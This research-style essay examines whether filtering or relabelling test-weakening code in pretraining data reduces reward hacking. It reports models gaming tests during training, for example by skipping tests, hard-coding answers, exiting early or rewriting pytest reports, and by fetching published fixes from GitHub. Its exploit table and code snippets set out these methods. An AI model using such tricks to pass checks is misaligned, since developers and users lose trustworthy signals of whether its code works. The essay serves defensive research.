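# Filtering or relabelling test-weakening code in pretraining data to reduce reward hacking

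## Why test-weakening code in training data might matter later

Test-weakening code makes a test suite easier to pass without making the program more correct. Examples include switching off a failing test to get a release out and writing a test that checks nothing. Large language models that write software learn from public repositories, which contain some of this code. Some people in AI safety suspect that this does harm later, when developers train the same models by trial and error and reward them for passing tests. A model that has seen people switch off failing tests may try it, be rewarded, and then do it more often.

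The proposed remedy is to remove test-weakening code, give it less weight, label it as bad, or rewrite it before the model learns from it. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that does this to human-written code and then runs the trial-and-error stage, so for now the case rests on related experiments and an argument about cause and effect.

### How a code model learns to pass tests

Training starts with pretraining, the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a fragment of text or code) across an enormous collection of documents. The larger of the two models that Xiaomi describes in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Next comes midtraining, a shorter stage of the same kind on selected data, which developers use to steer the model towards particular work. Alibaba's Qwen team used about 600 billion tokens of repository-level code in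 this stage, along with pull requests (proposed changes to a project), according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). Tests can sit beside the code they test in this kind of data, so a model can see the bug, the failing test and whatever the programmer did about it.

Post-training is everything after midtraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks itself and training makes attempts that score well more probable. When an automatic check scores the attempts, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For code, the check is usually a test suite.

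*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build such a task. They find a report of a bug in a public repository that has since been fixed, and they reset the project to a point before the fix. The model reads the report and edits the code. The developers then run tests that the model can't see, which fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. The model gets the reward if its code passes these tests.

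In Xiaomi's runs, each training step makes 16 complete attempts, called rollouts, at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 rollouts in all. In the simplest version of the method, a rollout's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of all the rollouts for that task. Suppose one rollout in sixteen passes and earns 1, while the other fifteen fail and earn 0. The average is 1/16, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 15/16 and each failure has −1/16. The update makes the successful rollout more likely in proportion to its advantage, regardless of how it passed. If it passed by tampering with the tests, the update reinforces the tampering. The advantage is also large on a hard task, because there are few honest successes to raise the average.

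This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it stands for. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely with two rewards. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass, and the true reward is 1 if the answer is correct. A rollout with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. Training does not use the true reward. An exploit is a particular way of hacking. *Coding or Cheating?* lists some familiar exploits, including changing or deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs, and making the program exit early with a success status.

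### Three snippets

Take a function that should return the median of a list but simply picks an element from the middle of the sorted list. For a list of even length that is wrong. Given 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 3, and the correct answer is 2.5. A test that compares the two will fail. Here are three ways to stop it failing without repairing the function, starting with a skipped test:

```python
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails on even lengths, fix later")
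def test_median_even():
    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

The test runner, pytest, never executes the test's body. It lists the test as skipped, and the run still succeeds if everything else passes. Many skips are legitimate, such as when a test only applies to Windows. This one is evasive because it hides a failure the programmer knows about.

```python
def test_median_even():
    result = median([4, 1, 3, 2])
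    assert True
```

A vacuous assertion is a check that cannot fail, whatever the program does. This test calls the function, so a crash would still show up, but the runner would report a wrong answer as an ordinary pass. The vacuous assertion is therefore harder to spot than the skip, which at least appears in the results.

```python
def median(values):
    if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
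    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

Here the test is unchanged, and the program includes special-case code that checks for the test's input and returns the expected answer. The test passes, but the program still returns 30 for the list 10, 20, 30, 40, when it should return 25.

How much each trick raises the reward depends on the training environment. Skipping a test or removing its checks works only if the model can edit the tests that decide the reward, so it gains nothing when the graders run their own hidden copy. Special-casing can still work against a hidden copy, but the model has to know or guess the test inputs. A habit learned from public code is therefore a danger only in environments where that particular trick can raise the reward.

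### The hypothesis, link by link

The worry about training data is really four claims in a row:

1. The corpus contains the pattern, often enough for a model to pick it up.
2. The model learns to produce the pattern when it writes code, which is more than recognising it.
3. The pattern appears in some rollouts early in reinforcement learning, on tasks where it earns the reward.
4. The reward makes it common.

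Nobody who has worked on a large codebase will doubt that test-weakening code exists, though its measured frequency depends on the rules used to find it. Research on code flaws in general supports the idea that models reproduce what they are trained on. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers and identifies 12 recurring relationships between flaws in training data and flaws in generated code. In one example, the training code calls a Python library that current versions of the language no longer include, and the model's code calls it too. But the review also notes that few studies change one property of the data while holding the model and everything else fixed. Such experiments would provide much stronger evidence than a correlation between bad data and bad output.

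There is less evidence about tests in particular. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) reports 512 "test smells" (recognised signs of poor test design) in test suites written by language models. One tool, Amazon Q Developer, produced some Unknown Test smells, which are tests with no assertion and so are close to tests with a vacuous one. Most smells are untidiness, though, and the count doesn't show whether the models copied the fault from people or simply wrote a poor test.

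The third claim is plausible because of the scale of training. At 25,000 rollouts a step, a habit that appears once in ten thousand attempts would still appear two or three times per step. The fourth claim has firm support once a model can reach an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues found that models went from hacking in almost no rollouts to hacking in most of them after fine-tuning on data with a trace of cheating in it. That cheating came from another AI model's answers in a small arithmetic environment, and the fine-tuning happened shortly before reinforcement learning. Human code scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens is a much weaker signal.

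The treatments act at different points in this chain. Removal takes the code out of the corpus, so the model cannot copy it from there. Downweighting keeps the code but makes it count for less in training, so the model should learn the habit more weakly. Labelling lets the model learn the pattern but marks the text with tags such as "good" and "bad", and the finished model is later prompted for the good kind (a method called conditional training). The aim is to keep a known pattern out of the rollouts. Rewriting replaces the pattern in the corpus with something else, for instance a repaired function in place of the skipped test, which also gives the model a better habit to learn.

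None of the four changes the reward, so if an exploit appears in the rollouts for any reason, reinforcement learning will treat it just as it would have without the cleaning.

### The rival hypothesis

The sceptical view is that the pretraining corpus matters little, because reinforcement learning finds exploits without its help. The model might find them by making thousands of varied attempts and being rewarded for whatever works, or the training environment might expose them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes in roughly this way between leaks that the environment creates, such as visible tests or a project history that still contains the fix, and shortcuts that depend on what the model does.

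In *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, a model may need little knowledge from pretraining to find the hack. The prompt tells the model that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its answer, and the environment lets the model's own code redefine that function. A model that learned nothing about skipped tests in pretraining could still combine these two facts to cheat the evaluation.

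Large training runs also show that removing known exploits can leave others in place. The Qwen team had already removed the obvious leaks from its repositories, but in the later stages of reinforcement learning the model found new ones. It reconnected the local project to GitHub, or downloaded the project's history with command-line tools, to get the real fix. The team eventually blocked such commands during training. Xiaomi had a separate AI agent attack its environments before training. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen during training, and each round of cleaning exposed further weaknesses until the agent found none.

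This is decent evidence that search finds exploits, but most of it concerns exploits other than weakening tests. The Qwen and Xiaomi models fetched a published solution, which takes a working knowledge of version control. A filter for skipped tests wouldn't remove that knowledge, and no developer would want it to. Pretraining data might therefore have no effect on whether models copy published fixes but still affect whether they weaken tests.

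The experiment by Khalifa and colleagues is more relevant because its exploits include overriding a test. They ran reinforcement learning on eight off-the-shelf models without seeding any of them, and two learned to hack, as the sceptics would expect. The other six did not, so search alone does not guarantee hacking, at least in models of that size and runs of that length. But all eight had presumably read a good deal of public code, including code that weakens tests, so that exposure does not guarantee hacking either. Khalifa and colleagues examined a hack by one of the two models, which left the test file alone and changed the target number in the problem to one it could reach. That looks more like improvisation than imitation of anything programmers commonly do to their tests, though confirming it would require a twin model that had never read such code.

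### Reducing and delaying

If cleaning the corpus lowers the share of rollouts with a rewarded exploit when reinforcement learning begins (the starting exploit rate, p0), it could either reduce reward hacking or only delay it. Reward hacking has been reduced if exploits level off at a lower rate than they would have without the cleaning, and only delayed if they become common later but level off at the same rate.

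A simple model shows why the worry is that filtering will only delay reward hacking. The model assumes that the odds of an exploit grow by a constant factor at each training step, doubling every ten steps. If the initial probability of an exploit is small, cutting it to a tenth delays the rise by about 33 steps, and cutting it to a hundredth delays it by about 66. In this model, even very good filtering only shifts the curve later by a fixed number of steps, without lowering the plateau.

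Delaying reward hacking could be enough to prevent or reduce it in two ways. The starting rate may be so low that no exploit turns up before the run ends, though one could still turn up in a longer run. Or the model may learn to solve the tasks honestly in the extra time. When all sixteen attempts at a task pass, every advantage is zero, so an exploit among them is not reinforced.

Reducing the share of cheating examples in training data can delay reward hacking without changing the level it eventually reaches, or it can lower that level too. Khalifa and colleagues varied this share in a fine-tuning set of fixed size. The small Llama model they tested eventually hacked in roughly 80% of rollouts at every share, and a smaller share only slowed it down. In two small Qwen models, the smallest share also led to a lower plateau, which for one of them was about 19%, compared with 45% or more at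 larger shares. These results come from fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about pretraining data. They do show that the effect can differ between models, and that a short experiment can mislead because a delay and a reduction look the same before hacking begins.

### Where the proposal comes from

Proposals to clean training data for safety began with other material. An early forum post, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, addressed the objection that good data is too scarce to throw away. It argued that this research makes up only a tiny fraction of the high-quality text in a modern dataset, and that developers already discard other good text for weaker reasons. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* more broadly proposed using existing language models to assess, filter and revise the whole pretraining set, so that the new model never learns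 behaviours such as deception. Anthropic has since used a classifier to remove potentially harmful information, pretrained models from scratch on the remaining data, and reported less harmful knowledge without other loss of ability. However, removing knowledge may be quite different from removing a habit such as weakening tests.

Reward hacking entered the discussion in January 2025, when *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reported that training models on invented documents about an AI's tendency to cheat, or not to cheat, could change how often they cheated. The documents discussed cheating but contained no demonstrations of it. Public code does contain demonstrations, and commenters on the post that month raised the question of treating those too.

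No lab appears to filter or relabel test-weakening code in its pretraining data. The Qwen team filters its pull requests for anomalous files and for overlap with benchmarks, but describes no filter for test-weakening code. The model-based filter in *daVinci-LLM* (2026) discards program-generated files and files with mostly hard-coded data or very little logic, so it might catch extreme special-casing by accident. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, finds that the large pretraining pipelines filter for properties close to readability and then report only whether the model's code works. Some pipelines drop files that consist mostly of assertions, on the grounds that test files are repetitive, but this removes meaningful tests along with empty ones.

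Two existing practices resemble filtering or relabelling test-weakening code. When the Qwen team builds tasks for training agents, it discards verification scripts that do not work, which in effect filters vacuous tests out of the training environments but not out of human code. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi took cases of hacking from early experiments with its model and turned them into midtraining examples in which the model notices its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues properly. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no figure for the effect. The team added these examples without removing any human code. Labs keep much of their data preparation private, so one of them may already be filtering test-weakening code.

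## Identifying the code to target

All four treatments start by finding the test-weakening code among millions of ordinary files. A simple search will find skipped tests, but it won't show whether the programmer had a good reason to skip them. A filter that ignores the reason will flag a lot of legitimate code, so most of the difficulty is in distinguishing that code from evasive code that looks the same.

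### The target classes

Skips belong in the same class as expected failures, which usually let a test run but stop its failure from failing the suite. Skipping a test that needs a graphics card is legitimate on a machine without one, as is marking a test as an expected failure because of a documented bug in somebody else's library. The skipped median test, with its note to "fix later", is evasive, and so is an expected-failure mark that a programmer adds to a test they have just broken.

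Vacuous and deleted assertions form another class. Replacing a failing comparison with `assert True` is evasive, and so is deleting only the line that fails. However, some tests have no assertion by design, such as a smoke test that only checks that the program runs without crashing. A programmer may also delete an assertion because the feature it checked no longer exists.

Special-cased outputs appear in the program rather than the test. A factorial function that returns 1 for the input 0 is legitimate because mathematicians define 0! as 1, whereas hard-coding the median function's output for its test's input evades the test. A good rule of thumb is to ask whether the special case would belong in the program if nobody had written the test.

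The last class involves mocks, which are stand-ins for things that a program depends on, such as a database or a web service. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, explain that mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but that a passing test is only reassuring if the mock behaves like the real thing. An online shop can legitimately test its checkout with a mock of the bank's payment service, so that no money moves. A mock is evasive when it replaces the very function under test:

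```python
def test_median_even():
    stats.median = Mock(return_value=2.5)
    assert stats.median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

This test passes whatever the real median function does, because it never calls it.

### Legitimate or evasive

Skipped tests are common. Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel (2024) ran the test suites of 50 popular Python projects for *DyPyBench*, and 1,672 of the 29,511 tests (5.7%) were skipped. They used a single software environment, so some of the skipped tests were probably for a different operating system or for hardware the machine lacked.

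The best evidence on why people disable tests comes from Java projects. In *How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?*, Kim, Yang and colleagues searched 122,000 commits (saved sets of changes, each with a short message) in 15 large open-source systems and found 3,111 changes that disabled tests. They then read the commit messages, code comments and bug reports for a sample of about 330. About 40% of the sample hid test failures. Another 24% were precautions while developers built or reworked a feature, and 12% disabled tests that people meant to run manually. The rest had various reasons, including trouble with outside software.

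The evasive share is at most 40%. Most of these tests failed because of bugs that developers were still working on, and many others were flaky, meaning that they passed and failed unpredictably. Only seven tests concerned bugs that nobody intended to fix. Counting only those seven as evasive gives a share of 2%. Including the bugs under repair raises it to 27%, and including the flaky tests and a few oddities raises it to 40%. Anyone building a filter has to decide which of these groups to count, and that choice could easily matter more than the detection method.

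A strict definition may be justified because a skip added in good faith can still hide a failure for years. Some developers filed a bug report as a reminder to re-enable a skipped test, which suggests good faith, but developers re-enabled only 31% of these tests after the bug fix.

### From text searches to language-model judges

Searching for text patterns such as `@pytest.mark.skip`, `@Ignore` or `assert True` is the least compute-intensive way to find candidates. It is fast enough for a huge corpus and works fairly well for simple questions. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) used patterns to sort changes to test files by the kind of check they added, and the results matched human labels in 86.7% of a sample of 384. Hora and Robbes detected mocks from names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and 94 of the 100 commits they inspected did add one. But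 the name alone doesn't show whether a mock replaces a database or the function under test.

Text patterns also produce false alarms. For example, a test that calls a helper function named `check_invoice()` appears to have no assertions, although the helper may contain them. Text patterns can also miss disabled tests, because some aren't marked as disabled in their own file. Chromium's *On disabling tests*, a guide for browser developers, lists several ways to disable a test like this, such as leaving it out of the build or naming it in a separate filter file. A test can also exit early with a success status if it finds no graphics card. The guide says that detecting disabled tests by parsing code is straightforward for some types and close to impractical for others.

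Syntax-tree rules are more precise. A syntax tree represents the structure of the code, so a rule can distinguish a real skip from the word "skip" in a comment. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai et al., 2026) uses such rules to grade assertions in Python tests. It grades `assertTrue(variable)` as weak, because checking a bare variable tests little of the program's behaviour, and `assertTrue(x > 5)` as strong, because it contains a comparison. By this standard, 88.1% of the assertions in human-written tests were strong. However, `assertTrue(len(items) >= 0)` also contains a comparison, and it can never fail because no list has a negative length.

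A rule for finding special-casing needs both the test and the program. It could extract the inputs and expected outputs from the test, then search the program for a branch that compares its input with one of the test inputs and returns the matching output. This would catch the median example, but it would miss code that identifies the list by its length and first element.

Some vacuous tests can be detected only by running them. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that looks for "rotten green tests", which pass even though at least one of their assertions never executes. In one, the assertion is inside a loop over a list that is always empty. The tool combines syntax analysis with a record of which lines ran, and found 427 such tests in 26 of 67 popular Java projects. Some of the tests it detects are legitimate. One, for example, has separate assertions for Java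 9 and for other versions, so only one set can run at a time.

Running tests takes a lot of work, because somebody has to get each project to build first. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers only Java because Java's standard build tools make it feasible to build many projects. Once the projects could be built, Martinez and colleagues' tool took between 1 and 20 minutes per project. A developer preparing a pretraining corpus could probably do this only for a sample.

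A trained classifier can use clues that nobody would think to write into a rule, such as the wording of the reason given for skipping a test. People label a few thousand examples as legitimate or evasive, and a small model learns to predict the label from the code and any accompanying context. The model outputs a probability that the code is evasive, and the developer chooses the threshold for flagging a file. A lower threshold catches more evasive code but also wrongly flags more legitimate code.

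The labels are a weak point. Two of Kim's team independently sorted the disabled tests by reason, and their agreement scored 0.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even with the project history and bug reports, they found no explanation for 32 of the tests. A classifier cannot recover reasons that nobody recorded, although it can average out careless labelling mistakes.

A language-model judge can take in much more context: the test, the program, the commit message and the linked bug report. It also costs the most per file, so it makes sense to use it only on files that cheaper methods have already flagged, or to label examples for a classifier. *Evaluating LLMs Effectiveness in Detecting and Correcting Test Smells (2025)* found that three older models (Gemini, GPT-4 and LLaMA) recognised only 22% to 33% of the Python tests that had no assertions. A syntax rule can detect missing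 assertions well, so there is little reason to use a judge for them.

The closest evidence on judging intent comes from records of AI coding sessions. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 sessions, about half of which contained reward hacking. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. The models had more trouble with hacks that depended on the meaning of the code than with hacks visible in its syntax. These scores may understate how well a judge would detect ordinary skipped tests, because an AI model wrote the sessions under instructions to make the hacks subtle, and newer judges would presumably do better. The benefit from comparison may well carry over to pretraining data,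 where a judge could look at several changes from the same project at once and learn what its normal maintenance looks like.

### What a commit shows that a file does not

Suppose the programmer responsible for the faulty median function neither skips the test nor removes the assertion, but changes the expected answer:

```diff
 def test_median_even():
-    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
+    assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 3
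```

The finished file contains a strict, normal-looking test, and any syntax rule would classify the assertion as strong. Comparing the two versions shows that somebody changed the expected answer to match the program's output. A reader who knows what a median is could spot this from the file alone, but most functions in real projects have no textbook definition. Deleted tests and assertions are even harder to detect, because they leave nothing in the finished file.

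The version history can also help show whether a piece of code is a disabled test. In the Java systems that Kim and colleagues studied, a test-file method without the usual `@Test` marker could be a disabled test or a helper that was never a test. They counted it as disabled only if an earlier or later version had the marker. They checked 584 of the changes their tool identified, including re-enabled and deleted tests, and found that it had identified 97% of them correctly.

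The other changes in the same commit are also useful evidence. If the program's behaviour changed and the test changed to match, the commit is probably ordinary maintenance. A commit is more suspicious if it weakens a test that had just failed and leaves the program unchanged. The commit message may explain why the test was weakened. The same line of code could come with either of two hypothetical messages, "Skip on Windows, no fork support" or "disable failing test to unblock release". Real messages are often less helpful, and some of the unexplained cases in Kim and colleagues' sample had little more than "Disable Test".

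Searching commit history also misses some weak tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites earlier research showing that design problems in tests are usually present from the first version. In those cases there is no better version to compare with. A search can flag harmless changes too. Kim and colleagues' tool wrongly classified a move from one testing framework to another as disabling tests, because the move removed a marker from the file.

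Commits and pull requests may also be more harmful than standalone files. A skipped test in a file may teach the model little more than the syntax. A commit or pull request in which a test fails and someone then skips it demonstrates what to do when a test fails, a situation the model will face in reinforcement learning. If that is right, a developer with a limited budget should start with the commits and pull requests in the midtraining data, although nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of document.

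### A worked example

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 test files, 30,000 match a rule for one of the target classes. Of those matches, 6,000 are evasive and 24,000 are legitimate, so the rule has a precision of 20%. Removing every match would discard four legitimate files for each evasive one.

A classifier then checks the 30,000 matches. It catches 90% of the evasive files (5,400) and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones (2,400). Of the 7,800 files it flags, 5,400 are evasive, so its precision is 69%, compared with 20% for the rules alone.

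However, the 90% recall applies only to files that match a rule. If another 6,000 evasive files match no rule, the corpus contains 12,000 evasive files, and the overall recall is 5,400 / 12,000, or 45%. Even a perfect classifier would raise this only to 50%, so to do better the developer would need rules that match more of the evasive files.

It is also hard to find out how many files the rules miss. In this example, about 0.6% of the 970,000 unmatched files are evasive, so a person who read 1,000 of them at random would find about six. Kim and colleagues had a similar problem. They could check the commented-out tests that their tool found, but they couldn't measure recall because they had no complete list of such tests.

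A recall of 45% might not achieve much. If the starting exploit rate is proportional to the number of evasive files in the corpus, which is a generous assumption, removing 45% of those files would cut the rate to 55% of its former value. If the odds of an exploit double every ten training steps, that delays the rise by about nine steps.

### Corpus patterns and observed exploits

Finding more test-weakening code only helps if it resembles what models do in reinforcement learning. EleutherAI, an AI research group, built coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable weakness in the program that checks the answers. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom worked with three exploits in their training environments. Both teams planted the weaknesses, so their lists show which exploits are possible, not how often models find each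 one without help. The table compares the main kinds with human code. The last column is a judgement, as nobody seems to have counted these patterns in a training corpus.

| Kind of exploit | How it earns the reward | Counterpart in human code |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing | Returns the expected answers for a small, fixed set of test inputs (EleutherAI) | Close: special-cased outputs |
| Skipping | Raises a skip in every test, which the checker counts as a pass (EleutherAI) | Close: skipped tests |
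| Always-true check | Supplies a validator that accepts everything (EleutherAI) | Close: vacuous assertions |
| Mocking the checker | Replaces the checker's comparison functions (EleutherAI) | Partial: mocks of the thing under test |
| Rigged equality | Returns an object that equals everything (Golechha and colleagues) | Few, mostly legitimate |
| Early exit | Ends the process with a success status before the assertions run (Golechha and colleagues) | Few in test files |
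| Altered report | Changes the recorded outcome to "passed" (Golechha and colleagues) | Few |
| Reading leaked answers | Opens a file that contains the expected outputs (EleutherAI) | Not test-weakening |
| Looking up the fix | Installs a newer release and copies the repair (*MiMo-V2.6*) | Not test-weakening |

The first three kinds are the best candidates for a filter because programmers write nearly the same code for nearly the same purpose. Special-casing may be the most valuable target because it is also the kind most likely to work against hidden tests, although finding it requires both the program and its tests.

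The exploits with few human counterparts still use ordinary pieces of programming. Python's own mocking library includes an object called `ANY` that equals everything, for tests in which one value doesn't matter. Many scripts legitimately exit with a success status. The closest human equivalent of the early-exit exploit is probably adding `|| true` after the test command in a build script, which makes that step succeed even if the tests fail. A filter that examined only test files would miss this. In Golechha and colleagues' environments, the exploit that alters the test report uses `conftest.py`, a standard pytest configuration file, so a rule targeting that file would mostly flag legitimate code.

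Models may also learn to special-case tests without imitating evasive code. EleutherAI reports that hardcoded answers often came from poor coding rather than a deliberate attempt to exploit the checker. At one early point in training, 35 of 56 successful exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their written reasoning. EleutherAI had fine-tuned this model on examples of other exploits, so the result doesn't show how an untreated model behaves. But it suggests that sloppy code in general could matter as much as code that hides a failure, and a filter for evasive code would leave most of the sloppy code in place.

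### What a perfect filter would miss

Even if a filter removed every piece of evasive test-weakening code and nothing else, the model would still learn how to skip a test from the legitimate skips, and it would still have the general programming knowledge behind the other exploits. At most, the filter could make the model less likely to try the familiar shortcuts first.

A code filter also misses prose that describes exploits. Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 invented news articles, papers and blog posts describing their three exploits, and trained models on them before reinforcement learning. Some real documents also describe exploits. EleutherAI's write-up explains how 24 of its 26 exploits work, and a filter that examined only code files would miss it. Finding such documents is probably easier than judging a skipped test, since they usually name the subject openly. Deciding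 what to do with them is harder, because people also learn from them how to prevent reward hacking.

Code written by AI models is another gap, and it is growing. Hora and Robbes studied 2,168 repositories that contained configuration files for coding agents. In 2025, agents made 7% of the commits that changed tests in these repositories, and 17% in the repositories created that year. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

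How bad these tests are depends on the measure. Banik and colleagues found that 80.2% of 86,156 agent-written changes to test files added only weak checks or no explicit checks, but many of those changes were to files that may already have had good assertions. Among newly created files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Their data end in July 2025. Jhanglani and colleagues graded individual assertions in whole files and rated 85.4% of agents' assertions as strong, compared with 88.1% of people's.

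Typical agent-written tests may be less of a concern than unusual ones. An agent that learned to exploit tests during training could leave those exploits in public code that the next model is trained on. A classifier trained on human-written examples might miss them. Developers could instead select the code by its origin. Hora and Robbes used the author and co-author fields to identify agents' commits, and the labels were correct for all 500 that they checked. This method would miss code that a person copied from a chatbot into their own commit.

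## Removing, downweighting, labelling or rewriting what is found

Once a detector has flagged a piece of code, the developer must decide how to treat it in training. The example for every treatment is the skipped median test with its note to "fix later". We assume for now that the detector was right to flag the skip as evasive.

### What each treatment changes

In pretraining, the loss for a document x adds up how badly the model predicted each token from the ones before it:

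```text
L(x) = − Σ log p(x_t | all tokens before x_t)
```

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. If we treat the line with the skip marker as a single token for simplicity, and the model gives it a probability of 2%, the line adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. The update then makes the model more likely to write a skip in a similar place.

Removing the file removes its entire contribution to the training loss. The model no longer learns from the skipped test, but it may also lose forty good tests in the same file. Developers usually fix the number of training tokens in advance, so they replace the file with others or repeat the remaining ones.

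Downweighting multiplies the file's loss by a number w between 0 and 1:

```text
L_weighted(x) = w · L(x)
```

With w = 0.1, the skip line adds 0.39 to the loss instead of 3.9, roughly as if the file had appeared a tenth as often. The rest of the file loses the same share of its influence.

Masking is more selective. It leaves a set M of offending tokens out of the sum:

```text
L_masked(x) = − Σ log p(x_t | all tokens before x_t),  for every t not in M
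```

Here M contains only the line with the skip marker. That line stays in the model's context when it predicts the function below, so the model is exposed to skipped tests without being trained to write them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares this with a stricter version that replaces the masked tokens with a placeholder. The placeholder hides the unwanted text completely but makes the surrounding text less coherent. If the masked tokens stay visible, the model may form an internal representation of them. That is probably desirable for skipped tests, since a coding model should understand them.

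However, masking a token removes it only as a prediction target. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that the token also serves as context for later predictions. In its experiments with deliberately corrupted text, masking the bad tokens failed because later predictions still relied on them. Keeping the loss on those tokens and marking them as unreliable did help. A skip marker is meaningful code rather than noise, so it may do less damage as context, but the result is a reason to consider labels.

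Labelling puts a marker in front of each line, or each larger segment, to indicate its quality:

```text
bad    @pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails on even lengths, fix later")
good   def test_median_even():
good       assert median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5
```

If s_i is a line and c_i is its label, the loss becomes:

```text
L_labelled(x) = − Σ log p(c_i, s_i | all labels and lines before them)
```

The model learns that test skips like this one follow the label "bad". When the developer later wants code from the model, they put the label "good" in the prompt, and the generation software can block the model from writing the label "bad".

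Rewriting trains the model on a different document, x′, so the loss is simply L(x′). One option is to remove the skip marker and repair the function:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    mid = len(s) // 2
    return s[mid] if len(s) % 2 else (s[mid - 1] + s[mid]) / 2
```

A lighter option keeps the skip and adds a comment that says what is wrong:

```python
# This skip hides a bug: median() is wrong for even-length lists.
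# Repair the function and run the test again.
@pytest.mark.skip(reason="fails on even lengths, fix later")
```

The comment works like a label in words if it comes above the skip. If it comes below, it teaches the model to skip the test first and criticise the decision afterwards, unless the developer also masks the skip line.

For a deleted assertion, the developer has to treat the commit that deleted it, since the finished file has nothing to mask or label.

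The choice of treatment seems to matter less than the detector's recall. Suppose the corpus has 100 commits that respond to a failing test, of which 80 repair the program and 20 evasively skip the test. A model that matched these frequencies would skip 20% of the time. Suppose also that the detector finds 9 of the 20 skips (the 45% recall from the earlier worked example) and has no false positives. Removing or masking those nine leaves 11 skips in 91 cases, or 12%. Downweighting them to a tenth of their original weight gives 13%, and rewriting them as repairs gives 11%.

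Labelling also gives 12% when the prompt has the label "good", because the same 91 commits carry that label. In this idealised case, the labelled model behaves exactly like the filtered one, except that it has also learned what to do when the label is "bad". But real models don't match frequencies exactly. They generalise from one kind of example to another, and only experiments can show how they do so.

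### The first comparison

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the comparison that later work on labels builds on. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens and tried to keep them from producing toxic text, leaking personal information, or writing Python code that breaks the PEP 8 style guide. For the code task, they used 1.5 million Python files and an automatic style checker, which scored each line by its number of violations per character.

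They compared the ordinary loss with five alternatives. Filtering dropped every document whose average score fell below a threshold and repeated the rest until the token budget ran out. Conditional training labelled each line, and on the code task a line counted as "good" only if it had no violations.

Unlikelihood training used the ordinary loss for good lines but penalised the model for assigning probability to the tokens in bad ones. For each bad token, it added −α log(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the token's probability and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large only when p is high. With α = 1, a token in the skip line with a probability of 2% adds only about 0.02.

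The other two objectives are forms of downweighting. Reward-weighted regression multiplied each line's loss by exp(R/β), where R is the line's score and β controls how steeply the weight falls as the score gets worse. Advantage-weighted regression replaced R with the difference between the score and the model's estimate of it.

Korbak and colleagues scored 4,096 samples from each model. As a rough guide to lost ability, they also measured how far each model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model. Conditional training offered the best compromise overall. It cut the average toxicity score by more than 90%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. On personal information, the model trained with labels throughout pretraining scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when labels were added only for the second half.

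The code task is the most relevant here, and it was the exception. Filtering produced the fewest style violations, ahead of labels. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with tests, the alternatives generally did worse than ordinary pretraining. Only filtering closed that gap, when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Labels did no better than the reward-weighted methods, and unlikelihood training came last. But filtering also moved the model's predictions furthest from those of Codex, the larger code model used for comparison, so the two measures of ability disagree. HumanEval tests programming more directly, so its result counts in favour of filtering.

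Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would bring out the bad behaviour. Models trained with filtering or labels resisted these prompts best, but their scores still worsened over ten rounds, with no clear plateau. One prompt that worked on the labelled code model was ten assignments on a single line, separated by semicolons. The model was given the "good" label and could not output the "bad" one, yet it still produced badly styled code (although part of the score came from the prompt itself). The equivalent for a coding agent would be a repository already full of skipped tests.

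The comparison applies only partly to test-weakening code. A style checker makes few mistakes, and a style violation is visible in the code, whereas an evasive skip may look just like a legitimate one. Style violations are also common, so the model had plenty of examples of both labels. Korbak and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left out the results because supervised fine-tuning did better. Their published comparison therefore doesn't cover training that rewards the bad behaviour, as a test suite may reward a skip.

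### Labels in later work

Labels don't have to cover the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with labels on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

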